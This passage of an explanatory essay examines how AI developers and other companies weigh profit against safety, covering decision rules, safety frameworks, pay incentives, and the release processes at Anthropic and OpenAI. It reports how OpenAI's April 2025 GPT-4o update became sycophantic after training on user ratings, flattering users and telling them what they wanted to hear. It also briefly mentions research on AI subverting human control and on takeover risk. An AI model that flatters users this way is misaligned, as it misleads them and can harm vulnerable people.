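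This describes how companies behave and isn't advice. Neglecting one goal while pursuing another can work well enough when the neglected goal can recover. A factory that falls behind on maintenance can often catch up, but a developer that causes a disaster while focusing on profit won't get the chance to make up for it.

| Rule | What the developer must decide in advance | Choice in the example |
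|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The cost of a disaster | Depends on L |
| Limit of 1% | The highest acceptable risk | Add safeguards |
| Strict priority for safety | Nothing except the order of the goals | Wait |
| Good enough (profit of 70, risk of 1%) | A target for each goal | Add safeguards |
| Goals in turn | Nothing | Depends on which goal is getting attention |

### Frontier safety frameworks as limits

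Frontier safety frameworks mostly set safety limits, since a developer that has the required safeguards is free to pursue profit. Limits like these are also one of Tirole's remedies, because they prevent whoever controls the company from choosing the most dangerous actions.

Aviation and nuclear power have used limits for decades, but most of theirs are probabilities of a bad outcome.

| Field | What the limit covers | Level | Who sets it |
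|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | Each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Aviation regulators |
| US nuclear plants | Severe damage to the reactor core | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, as a guideline | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| British nuclear plants | The death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | The Health and Safety Executive, in guidance first published in 1988 |
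| Frontier AI | A model's dangerous capabilities | Usually a description, without a probability | The developer |

Aviation regulators based their figure on past accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could destroy it, and divided the allowance among them, which limited each to one in a billion per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures. In addition, no single fault may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

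AI developers can't repeat this derivation, because they have no record of catastrophes and no list of the ways one could happen. This is a good reason to set thresholds on capability, which they can test directly. But a capability threshold doesn't limit the risk itself. OpenAI's framework, for example, gives no probability at which the risk from a highly capable model would count as "sufficiently" reduced, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the company had complied.

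An aircraft manufacturer also can't loosen its own limit, but an AI developer can rewrite its framework when the limit becomes expensive. Some have done so, as a later section describes. A voluntary limit therefore works more like a very large weight on safety, which the company can reconsider, than like a fixed limit.

British nuclear regulation also gives operators a reason to do better than a fixed limit requires. A risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is normally unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million needs little further work. Between these levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Within the limit, the rule is therefore a weighted sum that gives safety extra weight.

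To apply this method to the release example, suppose the upper limit is 1% and L is 2,000. Adding safeguards meets the limit, but the developer must still consider waiting, which would cut the expected loss by another 8 at a cost of 50, just over six times the benefit. British law doesn't fix the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The developer could stop at safeguards if the ratio were three, but would have to wait if it were ten. The method leaves room for judgement, but the developer must explain why it stopped where it did. Of the rules described here, this one is probably the best starting point for AI.

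### Safety budgets

People who want a developer to be safer often can't choose its decision rule and can only try to influence what it does. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on preventing AI systems from subverting human control, models this situation in its essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the simplest version of the model, the developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it uses this safety budget on the measures that reduce risk the most per unit of usefulness lost.

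Developers can be made safer by increasing their budget, perhaps by producing evidence that the risk is real, or by inventing techniques that reduce risk more for the same loss of profit. In the release example, safeguards reduce risk by 0.075 percentage points for each unit of profit given up, and waiting reduces it by a further 0.008 points for each extra unit. A developer with a budget of 25 would therefore add safeguards but not wait. If researchers cut the cost of the safeguards from 20 to 5, even a developer with a budget of 10 would add them. In the weighted sum, the lowest L that justifies safeguards would fall from 1,333 to 333.

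Redwood Research thinks this model works in two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but has to hurry, for instance because a reckless rival is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some limit, and the advocate gets to pick them. Valuable employees who threaten to quit might have this influence. They also know enough about the company to ask for useful changes and notice whether they happen.

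The model stops working when the pressure comes from people who disagree with the developer about what is safe. A developer that wants to calm its critics will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them, whether or not those measures reduce the risk much. A developer facing outside assessors will concentrate on measures the assessors can justify to their own audience. In these cases, a bigger safety budget may buy more measures that look reassuring but do little to reduce risk. Redwood Research therefore suggests considering how easily outsiders can verify a proposal and who will support it, as well as its cost.

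A law capping the annual chance of an AI takeover would, in principle, restore efficient choices, because developers would look for the cheapest way to meet the cap. According to a Redwood Research essay, this is unlikely to happen. Developers will probably impose takeover risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which no regulator would knowingly permit. If a developer still satisfied a legal cap, the essay suggests that the likely reason would be a faulty risk assessment rather than an overly high cap.

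The 10–20% forecast is one person's judgement, and the essay gives no calculation for it, but the concern about inaccurate assessments doesn't depend on it. In the release example, the company would make an extra $20 million by persuading a regulator that the 2% risk of releasing now was 1%. An aircraft manufacturer has a similar motive, but regulators can compare its claims with decades of failure data on similar parts.

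### How the answer depends on L and the probabilities

A weighted sum can look more precise than it is, because its answer can change completely when the estimates change. The table gives profit minus expected loss when L is 2,000, first with the original probabilities and then with all three divided or multiplied by ten.

| Chances of disaster | Release now | Add safeguards | Wait | Best option |
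|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the estimates | 96 | 79 | 29.8 | Release now |
| As estimated | 60 | 70 | 28 | Add safeguards |
| Ten times the estimates | −300 | −20 | 10 | Wait |

An estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened may well be wrong by a factor of ten. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 600 comparable releases without a disaster to show that the chance is below 0.5% per release. Expert opinion can help, but experts on AI catastrophe often disagree by more than a factor of ten.

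Suppose the developer thinks each row of the table is equally likely to be right. The average chance of disaster is then 3.7 times the original estimate, because the highest row dominates it. A developer using the weighted sum would still add safeguards, since that option is now worth 43, compared with 23 for waiting and −48 for releasing now. But the chance of disaster with safeguards would be 1.85%, so a developer with a 1% limit would have to wait. A limit avoids choosing L, but it depends on the probabilities just as much. Strict priority depends on them less, because it requires only a correct ranking of the options from safest to most dangerous.

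Even this ranking can change if waiting prompts a less careful rival to release its own model. If that model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance of disaster if the developer waits is about 2.1%, so waiting becomes the least profitable and most dangerous option. If the developer counts only disasters that its own model would cause, waiting is still the safest option. Hart and Zingales raise a similar problem about a clean company that would lose its market to a dirty one, but they leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

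Choosing L partly means estimating how many people a disaster would hurt and how much property it would destroy. To add these together, somebody has to put a price on a life. The US Department of Transportation has recently used about $13 million for each death prevented. At that price, and counting only deaths, the developer should add safeguards if a disaster would kill more than about 100 people, and wait if it would kill more than about 960.

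These figures come mainly from the extra pay that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. They may be reasonable for small risks that people know about and get something in return for, but people exposed to an AI disaster may not have agreed to the risk. The figures also give little guidance about human extinction, where the loss would include everyone who might have lived later.

More data wouldn't settle such questions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory* explains that many welfare economists treat comparisons between people's interests as value judgements. On this view, someone who claims that Jones gets ten times as much from a hot meal as Smith gets from a game of golf is claiming that society should trade one against the other at ten to one. A developer that picks L is making the same kind of claim about how to trade its profits against other people's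 lives.

A developer that uses a single formula therefore still has to measure safety, because it has to set L and estimate the probabilities. The formula makes disagreements easier to locate, because someone who objects to a release can point to the number they would change. It also makes the result easy to manipulate. With L at 2,000, a manager who wants to release immediately only has to lower the estimated risk from 2% to just under 1.5%, and few outsiders could prove that the lower figure was wrong.

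A developer can make this harder by fixing L before anyone knows which option it will favour, and by having people who don't benefit from the release estimate the probabilities. It can also publish the range of L over which its choice stays the same. With the original probabilities, adding safeguards is best for any L from 1,333 to 12,500, so two directors whose estimates of the cost of a disaster differ ninefold may still agree on what to do.

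## Tying pay and targets to safety

A developer that wants honest estimates of risk should get them from people who don't gain from a release. Such people are hard to find in a company that pays its staff partly for commercial success. Pay also influences smaller choices that a board never sees, such as whether an engineer spends Friday building a new feature or investigating an odd test result.

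### The two-task model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure one task much better than another. One example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

Their model also fits an engineer at an AI developer who can work on profit or on safety. Let x be the engineer's extra effort on profit and y the extra effort on safety, both measured relative to what the engineer would do for a salary alone. A negative y means the bonus has reduced the engineer's work on safety. Suppose a unit of either effort is worth 1 to the company.

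1. The company pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of measured profit. It measures x with some random error, and it can't measure y at all.
2. Extra effort costs the engineer ½x² + ½y² + kxy in time and energy. The number k is how strongly the tasks compete. If k is 0.8, each unit of work on profit makes the next unit of work on safety cost 0.8 more.
3. The engineer chooses the x and y that maximise the bonus minus this cost. This requires x + ky = b and y + kx = 0, so x = b/(1 − k²) and y = −kx.
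4. The bonus makes the engineer's pay depend partly on luck, which is as bad for the engineer as losing ½Rb². Here R is the engineer's aversion to risk multiplied by the variance of the error in measured profit. The company has to offer a higher salary to make up for this.
5. The company therefore chooses the b that maximises x + y minus the costs of effort and risk, which comes to b/(1 + k) − b²/(2(1 − k²)) − ½Rb².

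The best bonus rate is then:

> b = (1 − k) / (1 + R × (1 − k²))

This is a special case of the general formula in the paper. If R is 1 and the tasks don't compete, the best rate is 0.50. If R is still 1 but k is 0.8, the best rate is 0.2/1.36, or about 0.15.

| | Tasks don't compete, best bonus | Tasks compete, best bonus | Tasks compete, bonus left at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus rate | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
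| Change in profit effort | +0.50 | +0.41 | +1.39 |
| Change in safety effort | 0 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| Net gain compared with salary alone | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.19 |

In the last column, the company ignores the competition between the tasks. It gets a lot more work on profit, but it would have done better to pay only a salary.

Measuring profit more accurately hardly helps when the tasks compete. Eliminating the error would raise the best bonus rate on profit only from 0.15 to 0.20, compared with 0.50 to 1 if the tasks didn't compete. Measuring safety helps more. If the company could measure safety as well as it measures profit, it should pay a bonus of 0.36 on each, and the engineer would do more of both. If the company can't measure safety effort, and that effort is worth 1.25 times as much as profit effort, the best bonus on profit is zero.

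Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which the worker has a single stock of attention to divide and the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets none of it. Even a tiny bonus on the measured task would then attract all of the worker's attention, so the employer should pay a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The worker will still do something useful, because the model assumes that people will work up to some limit without a bonus and will divide that work as the employer asks.

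The result reverses if the tasks help each other. With k at −0.8, the best bonus rate on profit is 1.32, because work on profit also makes work on safety easier. Some safety specialists think this case is closer to the truth. Michaels (2025), who headed the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2009 to early 2017, says many business leaders wrongly believe they must choose between profit and spending on safe workplaces. At an AI developer, k probably varies by task. Making a model follow instructions more reliably helps both sales and safety, while another month of testing for rare failures delays revenue.

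### Experiments and earnings targets

Some patterns in business fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the difficulty of measuring a salesperson's results best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. They also note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus based on profit or sales. A franchisee owns the business, so has reason to protect its long-run value, which a hired manager might neglect to earn a quick bonus. But companies that choose different pay schemes may also differ in other ways.

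Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain, List and colleagues offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity. Quantity rose a lot and quality fell sharply among workers on a flat wage, while those already on piece rates produced slightly more with no change in quality. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2015), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues found that paying by quantity could even raise quality. They suggested that workers didn't know how well the employer could check quality, and took the piece rate as a sign that it could check it well. This is less reassuring for AI, because engineers who work on a model have a fair idea of how poorly anyone can check it for rare failures.

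Earnings targets can have a similar effect on a whole company. Financial analysts forecast companies' earnings, and a company's share price may drop if it misses the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether workers get hurt when managers try to meet these forecasts. They used OSHA's injury records for individual workplaces, such as stores and factories. Their own summary, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers as *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), describes a sample of 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, excluding finance and regulated industries.

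Injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher at firms that met or barely beat their forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably, after controlling for other factors. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, in records from 2002 to 2011. For a workforce of 10,000, that is roughly 46 more injuries a year.

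Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes some safety spending. The comparison firms, which missed their forecasts, also had financial trouble, so trouble alone can't explain the result. But nobody assigned earnings pressure at random, and some firms probably landed just above the forecast by luck. Managers under pressure may also have left some injuries unrecorded, in which case the true difference would be larger.

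The finding is consistent with Michaels's argument, because a cut in training can raise profit this quarter and lower it over ten years. But it suggests that managers sometimes act on the short-run trade-off. Anthropic now has public shareholders who compare its results with forecasts every quarter. A listed developer that expects to fall slightly short of a forecast could move a release forward or shorten a round of testing. The harm might go unnoticed for years, whereas a factory's injuries show up in its records the same year.

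### Bonuses for low accident rates

An employer can try to balance a bonus for profit with one for safety, but people may then stop reporting accidents. Pransky, Snyder, Dembe and colleagues (1999) studied workers in several industrial plants where managers aimed for zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, yet about 30% said such a problem had made them miss work or limit their duties. The researchers concluded that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting. This was a case study, so it can't show how much of the gap the incentives caused.

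Other evidence is more favourable to accident bonuses. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012, it found only two studies that had tested whether such schemes reduce injury reporting. Neither found a link, although several experts the office interviewed believed there was one. Fox, Hopkins and Anger (1987) followed two open-pit mines that gave workers trading stamps, which they could exchange for goods, when they and their workmates avoided injuries. Workers lost stamps if they failed to report an accident. Days lost to injury fell a lot and stayed low for years. The penalty may have discouraged workers from hiding accidents, and injuries that keep people off work are hard to hide anyway.

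The bonuses that the drilling company Transocean paid for 2010 show a different problem. On 20 April 2010 its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still told shareholders that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been its best year for safety. In a letter to the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, Transocean (2011) explained how it had calculated its executives' bonuses.

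| Part of the bonus | Weight | Payout for that part | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 25% | 67.4% | 16.9 points |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| New company software | 15% | 187% | 28 points |
| Total | 100% | | 44.8% of the target bonus |

(The letter gives the software payout as 173%, but its own scales produce 187%, which matches the total.)

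The safety part of the bonus had two measures. The first, recordable incidents per 200,000 hours of work, was 0.74, just missing its target of 0.73. The second added up scores for how serious each incident could have been, and its total of 35.4 was better than the target of 38.0. The formula gave a safety payout of 115%, so executives would have received more than the full safety bonus in the year of the explosion.

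By the letter's definitions, Transocean's safety statistics counted employees' deaths but gave them very little weight, although Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that they ignored the 11 deaths. The incident rate counts a death the same as any injury that needs more than minor first aid. The severity rate scores a death as 30 and a minor first-aid case as 1. If Transocean's staff worked 40 million hours that year (an assumed figure), nine deaths would add 0.045 to the incident rate and at most 1.35 to the severity rate. The company could offset both increases by preventing a modest number of minor injuries elsewhere. As at BP's Texas City refinery, the measures mostly tracked everyday accidents.

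Managers could also manipulate the severity measure, because they assign the first score to incidents on the rigs they are responsible for, though the company reviews their scores.

Transocean's pay committee could overrule the formula, and did so differently each year. It cancelled the safety part of the bonus after deaths in 2008, and the whole bonus after deaths in four regions in 2009. For 2010 the chief executive, Steve Newman, recommended cancelling only the half of the safety part that came from the incident rate, and the committee agreed. Newman's bonus was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). Going by the table, about $140,000 of this was for safety. Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after widespread press coverage, senior executives said they would give their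 safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

An AI developer that paid managers for a lower rate of harmful answers would make the same mistake. It could instead cancel the whole bonus after any serious incident, as Transocean did for 2009. This policy works best for events that are hard to hide, such as a death on a rig. If only a few engineers know about a near miss, the policy gives them a strong reason to keep quiet.

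### Executive pay and Microsoft's security bonus

Many large companies also tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that large US companies adopting such goals later had lower emissions and higher market values. This is encouraging, but emissions are much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) were more sceptical. They examined a hundred of the largest US companies and found that about half used such goals, which tended to cover only a narrow part of what mattered to workers and communities. They also found that most companies disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether executives had earned the money.

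Microsoft, which sells AI products and is a major investor in OpenAI, has linked executive pay to cybersecurity. It announced the link in May 2024, a month after a US government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese hack of officials' email accounts. Cybersecurity here means protecting Microsoft's systems and customers from attackers, which is only part of AI safety.

Financial goals decide 70% of the cash bonus for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and 50% for other top executives, according to the company's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). The rest depends on how the board assesses performance in three operational categories, one of which is security, according to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a profile of another Microsoft executive.

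GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reports that Nadella scored 117% of target on the financial goals and 151.67% on the operational ones in the year to June 2025, the first in which security counted. His cash bonus was $9.56 million. These figures imply a target bonus of about $7.5 million. If the three operational categories count equally, security earned him about $1.1 million, or just over 1% of his total pay. He would have received $750,000 less for a zero score on security than for a score at target. Most of his pay was in shares, whose value depends on security only as far as investors care about it.

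The operational score also combines security with the other categories, so shareholders can't tell from it whether security improved. Bebchuk and Tallarita found the same weakness elsewhere. But directors who use their judgement can notice a badly handled flaw that no count of incidents would reveal, and staff can't raise the score just by reporting fewer incidents.

The following year, Nadella's pay fell by about 6%, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that a 5% fall in revenue from Xbox content and services helped lower his cash bonus. A board can measure a decline in Xbox revenue more easily than a decline in security, which is open to dispute.

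As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to explain to shareholders each year how it pays its top executives. OpenAI, which is still private, has no such duty.

### Employee shares at Anthropic

At a frontier developer, shares probably matter much more than bonuses. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, an average of about $44 million each. If the estimate includes the seven founders, whose stakes are worth over $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth depended on the later share price.

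Shares are a very weak incentive for everyday work. An employee with $44 million of a $1.5 trillion company owns about 0.003% of it, so work that adds $1 million to the company's value earns the employee about $29. In the two-task model, this is equivalent to a bonus rate close to zero, which should hardly draw anyone away from safety.

A decision that moves the whole share price is different. If delaying a model by two months lowered the price by 5%, the same employee would lose $2.2 million. If the delay also removed a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic, it would save the employee $440,000 on average. Someone who cared only about money would therefore ignore harm to the public and oppose the delay unless it removed at least a 5% chance of bankruptcy.

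Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who wrote the sceptical study of executive pay with Bebchuk, told NPR that large financial stakes could influence how Anthropic's staff approach safety and risk. If a safety decision hurts the company's profits, he said, the share price will react and investors will have reason to apply pressure. He also thinks founders and employees could unite against the trustees who elect part of Anthropic's board. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

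Amodei answered these concerns when trading opened. He said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, and that the stronger financial position it gained from the listing only strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. A company with plenty of cash can afford a delay more easily than one running out of money. But his answer addresses the company's finances, while Tallarita's concern is partly about those of its employees.

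There are better arguments on Anthropic's side. Many of its employees joined because of its focus on safety, as Kreps herself noted, and they may care more about preventing a disaster than about making another million dollars. Wealth also makes it easier to resign in protest or argue with a manager. Shares reward the company's long-run value, so they discourage some shortcuts that an annual bonus would encourage. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger at Anthropic. The way staff debate a costly delay after the listing would be much better evidence than either side's predictions.

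### Other ways to pay people

The simplest change is to weaken or abolish bonuses for commercial results. In the model, this is better when safety is valuable, hard to measure and in competition with profit. It also requires no measure of safety, so it gives employees nothing new to game. The company gets less commercial effort and may lose people to rivals that pay more. Those who stay may care more about safety, though this depends on whether they stay for reasons other than comfort.

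Employers can also forbid some choices instead of rewarding the right ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that rigid rules can make sense when performance is hard to measure and reward. A developer might, for example, bar product managers from changing the deadline for a safety test. Rules like this only prevent shortcuts that someone anticipated.

Colleagues' opinions make safety partly measurable. Colleagues can often see whether an engineer investigates strange results or ignores them, even though no benchmark records it. Their opinions needn't be very accurate to help. If R is ten times as high for the measure of safety as for the measure of profit, the model's best bonus rates are 0.19 for profit and 0.08 for safety, and safety effort falls by 0.21 instead of 0.33. The main danger is that colleagues trade favours or punish someone whose warnings delayed their launch. Reviewers from another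 team would have less reason to do either, but would also know less about the work.

Delaying pay can help deter harm that takes time to appear. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for years and reclaim money after serious misconduct. Suppose a developer holds back $1 million from a manager for three years. If a rushed release has a 50% chance of causing a visible failure in that time, the manager expects to lose $500,000 by rushing. If it has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the expected loss is only $20,000, which a modest reward for launching early would outweigh. Delayed pay is therefore useful against hidden flaws that are fairly common, but weak against rare catastrophes, the worst of which would leave no company to withhold the money.

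A developer can deal with the competition for effort more directly by creating separate safety jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should give the hardest-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easiest to another, and the first worker should have weaker bonuses and a lighter load. A developer could then pay its sales staff large commissions without drawing its safety researchers away from their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how easily an employer can divide tasks. An engineer who trains an AI model can always save time by being less careful, and a separate safety team may not find out.

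The people who estimate a release's risk don't have to build the product, so their work is easier to separate from product development than careful engineering is. A developer could pay them a fixed salary and replace their company shares with cash or a broad index fund, so that they wouldn't lose money if a release were delayed. This would be expensive at Anthropic's current share price, because a good researcher would want compensation for giving up shares that might be worth tens of millions of dollars. But it would apply to a few dozen people rather than 5,300, and their estimates could affect the release of every model.

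## Deciding whether to release, delay or stop

A release decision usually has five steps. Staff gather evidence about the model, compare it with the thresholds in the company's framework and hear objections. A person or committee then decides whether to release, delay or stop the model, and the company records the reasons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted because of its hacking skills, describes the release decision in unusual detail. Staff tested several versions of the model during training, ran trials to see how much it helped people with dangerous tasks, and had outside experts probe it. Specialists wrote up the findings and colleagues commented on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the company's framework, then judged how far the model changed Anthropic's assessment of risk. Anthropic was also worried about damage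 to its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review to decide whether its own staff could use the model widely. Wide internal use began after the review, on 24 February.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take a lot of judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that Mythos and many other models already meet a very literal reading of this threshold, because they make such teams more productive in general. But it meant the threshold to describe something like constant access to a world-leading expert, and decided that Mythos had not crossed it. In a trial, nobody using the model produced a plan without critical flaws, while experts consistently produced largely workable ones.

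Anthropic's reading of its threshold is sensible, and the company said it would probably rewrite the wording. But a developer that interprets its own limit after seeing the results can often find a reading that lets it go ahead. Anthropic took a safer approach to a lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. It found it hard to be confident whether Mythos had crossed that threshold, so it applied the safeguards anyway.

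Mythos also scored so highly on many of the most concrete tests that Anthropic could no longer learn much from them. The company relied more on trends and on staff opinions of the model, and admitted that its judgements were becoming more subjective. Anyone who objects to a release is likely to rely on subjective judgement too, and may have to argue against objective commercial figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

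OpenAI faced this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and telling them what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to training, in which a model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That change and several others had each looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and staff offered other explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed the standing instructions that the update launched with, according to Georgetown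 Law's *Tech Brief*.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They tested these on some users, and a version known internally as HH stood out.

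| Check before launch | Result for HH |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | Among the best candidates, but these tests mostly cover malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some said it felt slightly off |
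| Test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI's managers had heard a fairly specific objection, but had no measurement to support it.

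Users complained as soon as the update came out. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

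The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also too sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had criticised for this. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains, so it faced the same trade-off when withdrawing the update as when launching it.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. But the cases show the kind of harm at stake when OpenAI chose how agreeable to make its model.

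### What changed at OpenAI

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

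OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after paying customers complained, saying they liked its warmth and needed more time to switch. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users still protested, partly because they found its replacement cold.

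OpenAI also kept the measure that had favoured HH. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A rise in daily use of ChatGPT isn't enough by itself to show that users are better off. OpenAI says that people returning to ChatGPT shows it is useful to them, which is often true, but the company had reason to doubt it as a general rule. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use is harmful, because lonely people may use chatbots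 more.

### Why the commercial figure tends to win

User trials are very good at measuring commercial gains but poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a company gives an update to 100,000 people and compares them with 100,000 who keep the old version. If 51% of those with the update return daily, compared with 50% of the others, the company can be confident that the gain is real, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.4 percentage points.

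Now suppose the update also pushes one user in 10,000 into a crisis. That is ten people in the trial, but 50,000 across the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. By OpenAI's later estimate, about 150 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week anyway. The two groups would often differ by more than ten by chance, so the company could miss the effect even if it counted every case.

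A manager may have a precise figure in favour of launching and only the testers' unease against it. Even if nobody can put a figure on the unease, the manager can weigh it by asking how much harm a fault would have to do to justify a short delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a week's delay costs $2 million, the unease has a 20% chance of reflecting a real fault, and a week of targeted testing has a 50% chance of finding that fault. The delay then has a 10% chance of catching a real fault, so it is worthwhile if the fault would do more than $20 million of harm.

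OpenAI described a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but its account leaves out a third option: it could have spent a week testing for flattery. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own.

A developer's release procedure could let a designated group of testers trigger a short delay without proving their case. To launch sooner, a manager would have to write down the objection and the reason for overruling it. Testers might object too often, but the company could check the record after a year to see whose judgement had been better.

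### Airlines after an accident

Commercial pressure doesn't always push companies away from safety. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve (2019) studied how airlines changed their fleets after accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing a suspect model makes an airline's fleet safer but hurts its profits, because the airline may have to sell the old planes at a discount and buy replacements at a premium. One might expect profitable airlines to replace suspect models more often, since they can better afford to.

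Gaba and Greve report the opposite in *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* (INSEAD Knowledge). Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, compared with 29% for those with high profits. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. They were also more likely to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was worst.

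Their explanation is that managers who are missing their targets start to worry about the company's survival and prioritize the goal that matters most for it. For an airline this is safety, because another crash could put a weak company out of business, while a rich one could survive the scandal. An unprofitable airline might also sell aircraft because it needs cash, so the sales alone don't prove that its managers cared more about safety.

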